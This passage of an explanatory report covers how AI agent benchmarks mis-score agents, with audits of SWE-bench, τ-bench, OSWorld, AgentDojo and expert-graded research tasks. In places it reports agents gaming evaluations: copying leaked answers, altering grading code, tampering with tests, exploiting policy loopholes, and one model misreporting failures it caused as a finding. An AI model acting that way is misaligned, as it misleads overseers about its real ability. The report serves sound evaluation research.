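At these error rates, an agent that correctly solves 60 per cent of the tasks would score 49 per cent, and a perfect agent would score 76 per cent. The published scores of 80.3 and 89.9 per cent are higher, which would be impossible if the rates were accurate and the same for every agent. The rates are only rough estimates, because they come from thirty tasks and the judge makes mistakes. But there is also reason to expect them to differ between agents. The tests were built around the human fix, so an agent that copies it never gets a false fail, while an agent that works out its own solution sometimes does. The grader can therefore give the agent that copied a higher score than one that is just as good at programming.

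### How far the auditors agree

OpenAI's two reviews of Pro differed by 49 tasks and also on what was wrong. Where the agent-assisted review had assigned a kind of flaw, the engineers' judgement overlapped with it in 74 per cent of cases. The Decoder reports this as agreement "in 74 percent of cases", which readers could take to mean agreement on whether a task was broken. The engineers formed their own view of each task first but could then consult the automated analysis, so fully independent reviewers might have agreed less often. The largest gap was over low-coverage tests, which the engineers chose as the most common problem for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark and the agent-assisted review for 4.1 per cent. Weak tests are easy to overlook because nobody has a reason to investigate a trial that passes.

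Wang and colleagues compared an automated auditor's findings with repairs that people had made without seeing them. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had corrected 21 flaws in 18 tasks. The auditor, built on a Claude model, found 14 of these flaws, or 17 counting partial matches. Separately, human reviewers confirmed 23 of 25 serious flaws that it had reported in SWE-bench Verified. They fully confirmed 73 per cent of a sample of 56 such reports from 12 benchmarks. These reviews measure how often the auditor raises false alarms, but finding out what it misses requires a comparison with independently identified flaws, as in Terminal-Bench 2.

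The auditor found more flaws that it considered serious when it read agents' transcripts as well as the task files. On average, it identified only 53 per cent of those flaws as serious from the files alone.

Disagreement remains because running the code shows what it does, but not what the instruction asked for. Anyone can confirm that the Open Library tests require two spaces. But competent engineers will disagree about whether an agent should have guessed a function's name from the surrounding code, because that depends on what one can fairly expect of a programmer. The share of broken tasks in Pro therefore depends on the standard used. It was 27 per cent by one reasonable standard and 34 per cent by another, and a better audit would not reveal a single exact value. Wang and colleagues add that the people best able to supply the correct answer are often those who wrote the benchmark and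 overlooked the flaw.

Even so, coding benchmarks have fewer serious flaws than those in most other fields. From the task files alone, the auditor reported serious flaws in 14.1 per cent of tasks from 24 coding benchmarks. Of the nine fields that Wang and colleagues covered, only mathematics had a lower rate, at 13.2 per cent. The rate was 20.6 per cent for benchmarks of tool use and other agent work, and above 40 per cent for medicine and safety. Repairs to coding benchmarks also continue. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), subtitled "A Cleaner, Harder-to-Game Coding Benchmark", introduced a revised version of Pro in October 2026.

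## Audits of benchmarks that check the state an agent leaves behind

An agent that changes a booking or a computer's settings usually produces no code to test, so many benchmarks check the final state instead. Someone has to decide beforehand which final state is correct. Two groups of auditors reviewed those decisions for the airline tasks in *τ-bench*, and each judged about half of the tasks faulty.

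### How τ-bench grades a conversation

The refund case used the airline rules from *τ-bench*. The benchmark has 50 airline tasks, with a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 bookings, and another 115 tasks set in an online shop. For each task, Yao and colleagues wrote a script for the simulated customer and an answer key listing the changes a correct agent would make to the database.

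A trial passes only if both the database and the agent's messages are correct. In one shop task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for cheaper versions. If she can do only one of these things, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know how much each option would save. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, change nothing else and mention the figures 54.04 and 41.64.

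Scripts must be written carefully to leave only one correct result. If a script omits the customer's preferred payment method, the simulated customer may name a different card in each trial, and an agent that follows her wishes will sometimes leave a database that doesn't match the answer key. Yao and colleagues therefore tried each draft script on an agent, read the transcript, removed ambiguities and tried again. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and checked those that the agent rarely or never passed. This preparation makes grading fast, but a mistake in an answer key affects every trial of that task by every agent.

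### An agent that does nothing

An agent that does nothing passes whenever the right response is a refusal, as with the uninsured customer. Zhu and colleagues found that doing nothing passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore scored 38 per cent on the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored roughly 35 per cent.

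The comparison shows that an airline score of 38 per cent is not, by itself, evidence of skill. Separate scores for refusals and other tasks would make this obvious, because the do-nothing agent would get 100 per cent on refusals and zero on everything else. GPT-4o was not necessarily worse at the job than the do-nothing agent. A working agent can fail a refusal task by giving in to the customer, while the do-nothing agent fails every task that requires a change.

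The benchmark should keep the tasks in which the agent is supposed to refuse, because an airline needs to know whether its agent can turn down a request. The grader could require evidence that the agent did some work, such as looking up the booking and giving the customer an explanation. The check on the agent's messages has a similar weakness. In another 2 per cent of the airline tasks, an agent could pass by reciting the entire database, because the grader only searches for the required text and ignores the rest of the message.

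### Faults in half the airline tasks

*SABER*, by Cuadron, Yu and colleagues at Amazon (2025), flagged 24 of the 50 airline tasks as faulty. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues flagged 25 in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), and learned of the Amazon audit only after finishing their own. They searched the transcripts of 13 models for tasks that agents passed less than 5 per cent of the time, or that stronger agents failed more often than weaker ones. Two language models then judged whether failed trials should have passed, and the researchers checked every task by hand.

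In nine of the 25 tasks, the answer key contradicted the policy. One key includes cancelling a booking for a customer with no health or weather reason, which breaks the same rule that decided the refund case. An agent that correctly refuses gets a false fail, and one that cancels gets a false pass. Another eight tasks had ambiguous instructions, which sometimes caused the simulated customer to make mistakes, such as mixing up the direction of a flight. The other eight had errors in the database, the tools or the grader, such as a cabin-upgrade tool that changed only the price.

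The two audits agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, with both flagging 20 and neither flagging 21. If each had picked about half of the tasks at random, they would have agreed on about 25, so the faults are mostly real, though nine tasks remain in dispute. The language models flagged more tasks than the researchers did, 35 for GPT-5 and 33 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These included 23 and 24, respectively, of the 25 tasks that the researchers considered faulty, but also 12 and 9 that they considered sound. A model can therefore produce a good list of possibly faulty tasks, but people still need to check it.

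After Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average share of tasks that an agent passed in all five trials rose from 20.8 per cent (10.4 of 50 tasks) to 40.0 per cent (10 of 25). The average agent had therefore passed only 0.4 of the 25 faulty tasks in all five trials. They conclude that the original benchmark hid about half of what agents could do. The rise alone doesn't establish this, because removing sound but hard tasks would also raise the average. The conclusion depends on the manual checks and on the agreement with Amazon's audit.

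Princeton University's agent leaderboard now has a page for each version of τ-bench's airline test. *τ-bench (airline, original)* carries a warning about 24 faulty tasks, while *τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows every result recalculated on the other 26. The best agent has an accuracy of 58.8 per cent on the original version. Passing only those 26 tasks would give 52 per cent, so this agent must sometimes pass a faulty task.

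Even after the tasks are cleaned, a single score does not measure every kind of failure. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer presses the agent to break the policy. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely as Gemini 2.5 Flash to give in and grant an improper refund, credit or upgrade, although the two models passed a similar share of tasks consistently. That difference would matter to an airline because real customers will also push for exceptions.

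The database comparison also misses skipped confirmations and false statements about the policy. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) therefore adds GPT-5 to *τ-bench* as a grader, which judges what the agent did separately from what it said about the policy. This covers more of the agent's job than the database comparison, but brings back the errors that model graders make.

### A loophole in the airline's policy

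In *τ²-bench*, the airline's policy does not allow the agent to change basic economy bookings. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 describes two ways the model got round this rule. It cancelled the booking and made a new one, or it upgraded the ticket to a cabin class that allows changes and then moved the flight. One of the simulated customers needed to travel on another day because a relative had died.

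Cancelling and rebooking is sometimes legitimate. Yao and colleagues illustrate the original benchmark with an agent that refuses to change a basic economy ticket but offers to cancel it and book another, which the policy allows because the customer bought the original ticket less than 24 hours earlier. Anthropic also found that Claude stopped using the loopholes when the policy explicitly ruled out every route to a change. The earlier wording apparently did not express what the airline wanted, and the answer key was based on an intention that the agent could not read.

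Anthropic corrected this and several other faults in the airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's score then rose from 70.1 to 87.8 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose only from 70 to 77.4 per cent, so two models that had seemed equal were now ten points apart. Claude Opus 4.1, which had been seven points behind Sonnet 4.5, moved half a point ahead of it. Anthropic had an interest in a correction that favoured its newest model, but it submitted the changes to the benchmark's authors, and the independent audits support the view that many tasks needed repair. Anthropic advises against using the original airline tasks to compare models.

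### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned problems like these into a checklist for people who build or use benchmarks. They based it on 17 widely used benchmarks, earlier reports of flaws and their own experience, then applied the checklist to ten of the benchmarks.

The checks for *task validity* concern how the test is set up. Designers should specify which versions of the tools an agent has, keep outside services available and stop the test if one goes down. Each trial should start with nothing left over from earlier ones, the agent should have no access to the answers, and the environment should not change after the benchmark is released. Designers should also verify the answer key, write a program that solves each task and investigate odd results. An easy task that agents always fail may be impossible, and agents that succeed only at hard tasks may have found a shortcut.

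The checks for *outcome validity* depend on what the grader examines. A comparison of final states needs to accept every correct result and detect unwanted changes, as the refund case showed. A text search should account for synonyms and negation, and reject a response that lists every possible answer. If a model does the grading, the designers should document how often its grades match people's grades and its own grades when it repeats the task.

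The third part, *reporting*, matters most for flaws that nobody can fully remove. Designers should publish the tasks and the grader, explain which ability they are measuring, and estimate how much known flaws affect scores. They should also report statistical uncertainty and suitable baselines, such as a do-nothing agent, which takes almost no effort to run.

Seven of the ten benchmarks had flaws in task validity, seven in outcome validity, and all ten in reporting. Eight did not acknowledge weaknesses in their design or implementation. Zhu and colleagues put the resulting errors at up to 100 per cent in relative terms, meaning that a score can be entirely error. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, agents could tamper with the tests and score 100 per cent without completing any job. Loose answer checking in WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, raised scores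 by 1.4 to 5.2 per cent.

Most of these figures measure what a trivial or dishonest agent could gain, so published scores were not necessarily wrong by the same amount. The KernelBench figure is closer to an actual error. This benchmark tests small programs for graphics processors on random numbers, but always in the same array shapes and memory layouts. When Zhu and colleagues re-examined programs that agents had already written, they found the benchmark had overstated the share of correct ones by 31 percentage points.

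They also used the checklist to repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known security holes in web applications. For one type of attack, the grader had accepted signs of an attempt as proof that the attack worked, which inflated scores by 32.5 percentage points. For another, agents passed so consistently in trial runs that the designers became suspicious and found an unintended route to the target. Closing it cut success rates by 10 per cent. Overall, the repairs reduced the overestimate by 33 percentage points, and security experts confirmed the result.

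### False fails in computer use

Computer-use agents operate ordinary programs as a person does, by clicking and typing on the screen. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 published trials that five benchmarks had graded as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently reviewed each trial's reasoning, actions and screenshots. The models disagreed on 74 trials, about either the verdict or the kind of failure. Two groups of people then reviewed those 74 and another 30 that the models had agreed on, without seeing the models' answers or each other's. Dong and colleagues used the models' shared verdict for the remaining 46.

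They concluded that 23 of the 150 failures (15.3 per cent, 95 per cent confidence interval 10.4 to 22.0) were not the agent's fault. Sixteen were false fails and seven came from broken tasks.

| Benchmark | What the grader examines | Failures audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Files and settings on a virtual desktop computer | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| WebArena | Answers and page contents on simulated websites | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
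| VisualWebArena | The same, for tasks that also involve images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| WorkArena | Records in the business software ServiceNow | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AssistantBench | Answers to questions about the open web | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The errors differ with what the grader examines. WebArena's grader marked an agent wrong even though it had correctly listed five book recommendations. In AssistantBench, an agent looking for a place to eat met a search-engine error and then a bot check. One OSWorld task requires the agent to find the battery level of a virtual machine that has no battery. WorkArena's graders made no detectable mistakes in 24 trials, perhaps because its results are entries in defined fields, but that is too few trials to rule out occasional errors.

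All eight false fails in OSWorld occurred because the grader did not allow for a valid alternative solution. For example, if the task is to install a music player and the grader checks only the folder that one installer uses, an agent that chooses another installer fails even though the player works. *τ-bench* avoids this by scripting its customers so that each task has only one correct result, but ordinary requests on a computer often have several. Listing them all in advance is hard, and people who write graders tend to think first of how they would do the task themselves.

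OSWorld also depends on live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks no longer worked because the sites' layout, address or function had changed. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score on the 46 tasks by 28 percentage points. Thirteen broken tasks out of 46 can't lower any agent's score by more than that, so the usual loss is probably smaller.

Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, propose replacing the fixed script with a second agent that investigates the result. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of what the first agent did. If these aren't enough to decide, it looks at earlier screenshots, and finally it inspects the computer for changes that never appeared on the screen. Checking a task is often easier than doing it. Buying a book takes many steps, but confirming the purchase only takes a look at the order page.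 Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.9 per cent of the tasks in a revised version of OSWorld, and as a checker it was right in 83.1 per cent of cases. About one verdict in six was still wrong, so such a checker would also need to be audited.

Dong and colleagues point out that they could not find false passes because they sampled only failures. Their 15.3 per cent is a share of failures, so we cannot use it to work out what share of all verdicts was wrong or whether the agents' true failure rates were lower than reported. The models that helped Kirgis and colleagues could not find false passes either, because they were told to skip every trial that had passed. Both audits were therefore much more likely to find errors that had lowered an agent's score than errors that had raised it.

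### Contradictions between the parts of a task

A task can be broken even when each of its parts looks correct. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups defects by whether they lie in the reference solution, the grader, the instruction or the environment, and divides these four categories into 14 kinds. For example, a reference solution may use the wrong data, a grader may allow too little numerical tolerance, an instruction may contradict itself, and an environment may lack a program that the task needs.

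Their auditing program, BenchGuard, gives all four parts to a language model and has it look for contradictions. In ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, one instruction asks for drugs in SMILES, a notation for chemical structures, but the grader looks for the drug's ordinary name. Another instruction names one file of heart recordings, but the reference solution reads a different one. Both tasks had passed several rounds of human review. Tu and colleagues suggest that designers become attached to their own solution and stop noticing the choices it contains, so they leave those choices out of the instruction.

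BenchGuard found 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench that the benchmark's creators confirmed. It also audited 50 bioinformatics tasks in which specialists had already identified 24 problems, and five models together found 20 of them for less than $15. Nobody checked all of its other reports, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

### Tools that report changes they did not make

None of BenchGuard's 14 kinds covers a tool that falsely reports to the agent that it has done something. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026) looked for such tools in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* They turned each tool's description into a list of conditions and promised effects, called the tool in a fresh environment, and compared the state before and after. They did not count a deliberate simplification as a defect if the agent could read about it.

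AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, has 25 simulated tools that change something. At least five do not work as described. The tool for editing scheduled payments cannot turn off a recurring payment, but still reports that it has updated the payment. Another tool should remove a canceled event from the calendar, but the event still appears in listings and searches. A third should email an invitation to a new member of a Slack workspace, but never does.

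The true number may be higher than five. The checker crashed on three tools, and it detected only 11 of the 51 defects that Bellibatlu and colleagues planted in the tools of several benchmarks. Some of the planted changes may have had no effect, but a clean result from this checker is still weak evidence that a tool works.

The clearest case comes from MedAgentBench, which simulates a hospital's patient records. When an agent orders a test or enters a measurement, the tool replies that it has carried out the request, but the record does not change. The designers mention this in their paper, but not in anything the agent reads. The grader treats the tool's reply as evidence of success. The benchmark's published success rates for such actions, which range from 0 to 71.33 per cent across 12 models, therefore measure whether the agent sent a correct request. That is a useful skill, but an agent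 that checks the record afterwards would find its entry missing and might reasonably send it again.

Comparing final states can miss a faulty tool. In *τ²-bench*, the tool that cancels a flight booking never makes the seats available again. The grader uses the same tool to produce the expected database, so both databases contain the same error and still match. Another tool adds mobile data to a phone line without checking that the line is active, despite its documented requirement to do so. Bellibatlu and colleagues constructed 1,120 sequences of actions in which an agent adds data to a suspended line. The grader passed all of them until the researchers repaired the tool, after which it failed them all. None of the benchmark's reference solutions adds data to a suspended line, so the experiment shows that the grader can pass sequences that exploit the fault, but not that the fault affected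 any published score.

### Passes earned by shortcuts and leaked answers

Even when a benchmark's tools work and its answer key is correct, an agent can reach the right final state without doing the work. Kirgis and colleagues collected examples from several research groups. Web agents found a public copy of the benchmark and took the answer from it instead of researching the question. Another agent was supposed to rerun an analysis to reproduce a figure, but read the result in an accompanying document. Others wrote programs that returned the expected answer without calculating it, or altered the code that graded them.

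The leak can also come from the people running the test. In December 2025, Princeton's leaderboard page *TAU-bench Airline* announced the removal of all results for one scaffold because the examples the scaffold gave the model included tasks from the test. The model had done nothing unusual, and only someone who inspected the scaffold's files or the full text given to the model could have noticed the leak.

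Kirgis and colleagues argue that a benchmark is supposed to predict how an agent will do elsewhere. They are replying to some people who would count an answer found online as a success, because finding it is a skill and customers rarely care how an agent got its result. The reply seems right for estimating a failure rate, as it did for memorized bug fixes. But if the agent would have the same information at work, using it is part of the job, and the evaluator should say so in the task.

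Evaluators can find the crudest shortcuts by running an agent that does nothing before they run any real agent. If it passes a task, that task gives credit for no work. They can also run other agents that ought to fail, such as one that gives the same answer every time. These tests can't detect shortcuts that take some skill. On a refusal task, a pass by the do-nothing agent may mean only that the grader needs a second condition.

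Reference solutions expose tasks that cannot be passed, but they help less when the designer is wrong about the correct answer. In *τ-bench*, the answer key is a list of actions, so carrying out those actions always produces the expected database, even if one of them cancels a booking that the policy protects. To find such a fault, someone has to solve the task from the policy without seeing the key, or run many trials. Anthropic advises that if a leading model never passes a task in many attempts, the task is more likely to be broken than too hard.

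Other shortcuts show up only in transcripts. Kirgis and colleagues recommend that evaluators decide what they are looking for, write precise criteria, check a model's labels against human labels on new examples, and then compare how often the behaviour occurs in passed and failed trials. If agents try a shortcut only in trials that fail anyway, it has not inflated the score. This method costs money and is subject to model graders' errors, but spending the same budget on more trials would only repeat an undeserved pass without revealing it.

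Anthropic used such a procedure when it gave Claude Opus 4.5 web access for Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. It flagged correct answers whose transcripts showed signs that Claude had found the solution online, had people review every flagged case, and changed the confirmed ones to failures. Anthropic searched less thoroughly when it tested earlier models, and warns that their scores may not be comparable. A stricter search for undeserved passes can give a model a lower score than an equally capable predecessor.

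## Work that only an expert can grade

A program can grade a bug fix or a booking because someone has already decided what the result should be. Nobody can write such a program for a research paper or a well-designed chart, so people who know the field have to judge the work. Even for code, tests cover only part of what matters. Maintainers also ask whether a change is readable and follows the project's conventions, because they have to maintain the code after merging it. A test suite is therefore a *proxy*, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what people want. Experts have to judge the same work to establish how good a proxy it is.

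### Maintainers review code that passed the tests

METR (2026) made this comparison for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes written by four Claude models and GPT-5. Of these changes, 265 had passed the tests. METR mixed in 47 human fixes that the projects had merged years earlier, and did not tell the maintainers who had written each change. It asked them to judge the changes as they would in their normal work, but not to object to missing new tests. This exception favoured the agents.

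Depending on the model, the maintainers would have merged between a third and a half of the AI changes that passed the tests. But they also rejected 32 per cent of the human fixes. METR treats that as reviewing noise and divides every merge rate by 68 per cent, so an agent with a merge rate of 34 per cent gets an adjusted score of 50 per cent. After this adjustment, the maintainers' scores were still 24 percentage points below the test scores on average (standard error 2.7 points). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

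The adjustment is rough. The maintainers may have recognised some human fixes, because these are now part of their projects. If so, the true noise is greater than METR allowed for, and the agents' scores should be higher. The division also doesn't account for reviewers accepting bad work by mistake, and correcting for that would lower the agents' scores.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting a change: it did not properly resolve the issue, it broke other code, or its quality was poor. A change that doesn't resolve the issue is a false pass by any standard, but one that works and is badly written is a false pass only if the task was to produce something the project would accept. SWE-bench asks the agent only to resolve the issue. The balance between these reasons differed by model. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers rejected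 most of the additional passing changes for quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved the quality. The agents had one attempt, whereas a human programmer would have received comments and revised the work, so METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code. It tested no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

METR used the remaining 31 changes, which had failed the tests, to look for false fails. They covered 27 issues, and the tests had rejected a valid change for only one of them. This does not necessarily contradict OpenAI's finding of serious flaws in at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16 per cent), because one case in 27 is compatible with a true share of up to about 19 per cent, and METR had not chosen the changes at random.

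The choice of grader greatly affects forecasts. METR often describes an agent by its *time horizon*, which is how long a person takes to do tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes when tests graded its work and 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR considers the exact values unstable because few SWE-bench tasks are very short or very long, but it is confident that the tests greatly overstate the horizon.

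The gap may be different for bigger jobs, because the human fixes in this sample average about 17 lines. METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025) compared tests with manual review on 18 issues whose human fixes averaged more than 500 lines, but it covered only one model, and METR's own staff did the reviews.

### Epoch AI grades agents as employees

Most office work comes with no tests. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, turned some of its own routine work into tasks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the October round in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, research design, short research reports, interactive data tools and research on data centres. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, about as much background as a new employee would get, and one attempt at each task without human help.

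Epoch scored the results with a *rubric*, a written list of what it would expect from an employee. The score is the share of items the work satisfies, and 100 per cent means that Epoch could hand the task over to the agent. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average score, 65 per cent. They count this as failure because Epoch would have rejected each piece of work from these models or sent it back for revision. The missing items can also be the most important ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

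*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported on six models, including the two newest leaders. None met the employee standard on any task. Hand grading gave Claude Fable 5.2 an average of 82 per cent and GPT-6.2 Astra 65 per cent, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

At the employee standard, both agents had a failure rate of 100 per cent. Their rubric scores differ because a rubric gives partial credit. These scores indicate how much of the work a person still has to repair, but not how long the repair takes. Two Claude models met a lower standard, analysing a data centre as well as a contractor would. An evaluator who reports a failure rate for this kind of work therefore has to say whose standard it refers to.

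The 17-point gap is large, but it amounts to less than two whole tasks in a set of eleven equally weighted ones, and a second attempt could have changed it. The choice of tasks also affects the result. Before the October round, Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try. Dropping it makes sense for tracking what agents still can't do, but it means the averages describe the harder part of Epoch's work, and it helps explain why no model passed any task.

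The Remote Labor Index is a benchmark of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators grade the agent's work by comparing it with what a paid professional delivered for the same project, not by using a rubric. The agent succeeds if its work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives a success rate of 15.8 per cent for Claude Fable 5, compared with 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the benchmark appeared, though the newer models also had better scaffolds.

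### Research questions without a public answer

Few people can judge an answer to a new research question. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on two papers under review at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An agent received the central question of each paper and had to write its own paper. The original papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't find their answers online. The researchers who wrote them had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agent's papers as they would any conference submission.

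One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new tables of data no longer resemble a model's training data. The agent, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenClaw scaffold, had six days for each question, with $3,000 for model calls and further credit for GPUs.

The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. David Africa, who graded the first, called the experimental choices "bizarre". Viet Nguyen objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing faulty GPU set-ups, running hundreds of experiments and supplying code to reproduce every result. A grader that checked only whether the code ran would therefore have passed both trials. But the agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets,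 gave up the most ambitious ones within ten hours and spent less than half of the money for model calls.

Two failures do not establish a high failure rate, because an agent that wrote an acceptable paper half the time would still fail twice in a row a quarter of the time. The reasons for the rejections are stronger evidence than their number. Both reviewers described similar faults, and many of these reappeared when the researchers gave one of the questions to GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold.

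The graders were not neutral, because they knew an AI had written the papers and each had already answered the question in another way. Some of the researchers who led the study are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. The researchers disclosed this and released the reviews so that others could check them.

Anonymous peer review would hide the author's identity, but it makes selective reporting easy, as demonstration videos do. An agent can write papers cheaply, so a developer can submit many and announce only the acceptances. AI Scientist-v2's developers did disclose that they submitted three papers to a workshop and that one scored above the acceptance threshold.

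### Experts disagree most about borderline work

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round of review.

These figures fit together if each committee accepts about a quarter of the papers. Half of the first committee's acceptances, or 12.5 per cent of all papers, are then papers that the second committee rejects, and the same holds in reverse. The committees agree on the other 75 per cent, which sounds respectable until one works out how often they would agree by chance. Two committees that each accepted a random quarter would agree on 0.25² + 0.75², or 62.5 per cent. Statisticians allow for this with Cohen's kappa:

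kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The chance-corrected agreement here is (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or about 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

Disagreement between experts matters less when the work is far from the borderline. METR's maintainers turned down a third of the human fixes, mostly over finishing touches, and on average they thought those fixes were 90 per cent of the way to being acceptable. The two agent-written papers were so weak that another pair of experts would probably have rejected them too. As agents improve, more of their work will fall near the borderline, and a single expert's verdict will become less reliable.

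Evaluators can reduce the noise in expert grades by giving each piece of work to several experts, but that leaves less time for more trials. Because expert review is slow, the studies with the least certain ground truth also have the fewest trials. Kirgis and colleagues could study only two papers because a thorough review took days, whereas a program can compare the databases from a thousand refunds overnight.

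### Putting a model in the expert's place

The obvious way to run more trials is to have a language model grade them using the expert's rubric. Evaluators break the expert's standard into specific statements, such as "the conclusion follows from the experiments", and have the model judge each one separately. To calibrate the model, they have it and the experts grade the same sample independently, rewrite the statements that cause disagreement, and check the revised rubric on fresh examples.

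In the audit of *τ-bench*'s airline tasks that Kirgis and Kapoor also worked on, GPT-5 agreed with the researchers on whether a task was faulty in 36 of 50 cases (72 per cent), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed in 40 (80 per cent). Chance would produce agreement in 25 cases, which gives a rough kappa of 0.44 for GPT-5 and 0.60 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The evidence is weaker for research papers. In the NeurIPS study, the agents could send drafts to a model that acted as a referee. The referee found many of the same faults as the human authors and never accepted a draft. But it was too lenient, mostly choosing "weak reject", and it listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones. A separate tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents cited this in their final reports. The referee was right to reject the drafts, but this doesn't show that it can tell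 good papers from bad, because both papers were bad and a grader that rejected everything would have done as well. To measure its accuracy, evaluators would also have to give it papers that experts accept.

A model's approval means little unless its verdicts have been checked against human decisions. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that wrote five papers on questions it had chosen itself. AI reviewers considered the papers borderline or better for a workshop, but nobody compared their verdicts with human decisions. Models may also favour their own work, since Hong found that they preferred it to better work by people.

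If evaluators know how often a model grader errs, they can correct for it. Suppose the grader passes 60 per cent of a thousand trials, and an expert check shows that it accepts 90 per cent of good work and 20 per cent of bad work. The true success rate *s* then satisfies 0.9*s* + 0.2(1 − *s*) = 0.6, which gives 57 per cent. But if the 20 per cent comes from ten false passes among fifty pieces of bad work, the grader's true rate of accepting bad work could easily be 30 per cent, which would make *s* 50 per cent. Experts would have to grade more of the work to determine which estimate is closer.

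### Making the result checkable

The same amount of expert time covers more trials if the experts settle the correct answer before the trials begin. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) did this for factory quality control, where an analyst must decide at each stage whether the data justify moving to the next. For example, measurements are useless if the instrument is unreliable. Under an industry rule, the instrument may account for at most 30 per cent of the variation and must distinguish at least five categories.

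Many of the 97 tasks come in versions that differ only in their data. The instrument passes the check in one version and fails it in another, so the agent should continue in the first and stop or change course in the second. An agent that always does the same thing can't get both right, which avoids the problem of the do-nothing agent on *τ-bench*. Across 13 models, when agents should have continued, they did so 92 per cent of the time, but when they should have stopped or changed course, they did so 19 per cent of the time. Often they reported the failed check correctly and then ran the analysis anyway.

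A program can calculate these figures for any number of trials, but it counts every forbidden calculation as an error, even if the report ignores the result. Certified quality specialists read a sample of reports without knowing which agent had written them, and estimated that the reports acted on invalid evidence in 47 per cent of such cases, with an interval from 31 to 61 per cent. The samples differ, but this is far below the 81 per cent error rate implied by the program's results. Some agents evidently ran a forbidden analysis and then didn't rely on it. Peng and colleagues had also corrected the program after an earlier expert review showed that it did not accept a valid alternative to one statistical test.

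The default instructions didn't mention that stopping could count as finishing the job. Adding this raised one agent's share of correct decisions to stop or change course from 23 to 79 per cent, but lowered its share of correct decisions to continue from 82 to 67 per cent. Some of the failures therefore came from uncertainty about what the task allowed, although 12 of the 13 models still got fewer than half of the stopping decisions right.

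Evaluators can check even the invention of a research method if they set a fixed goal. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which agents try to improve how a model learns. Their score is the improvement they achieve, as a percentage of the improvement from a recent human invention that they have never seen. The best score was 15 per cent. No referee has to judge whether the method is original or the write-up persuasive, and evaluators can repeat the test as often as they can pay for the computing.

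Tasks with a fixed measure give the agent a goal, a way to track progress and the knowledge that a better method exists. The agents in the NeurIPS study had none of these. They had to decide which evidence would answer the question and when to abandon an approach, and they made those decisions badly. A fixed measure also doesn't count discoveries that its designers weren't looking for.

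## Statistical theory: estimating a failure rate from repeated trials

Eight successes in ten trials do not establish that an agent succeeds 80 per cent of the time, even if the grader never makes a mistake. An agent that succeeds only 60 per cent of the time would do at least that well in about one in six sets of ten trials. Evaluators can use statistical theory to calculate the range of success rates that fit such a result, and to work out how much averaging over many tasks reduces the error, if at all.

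### A coin for each task

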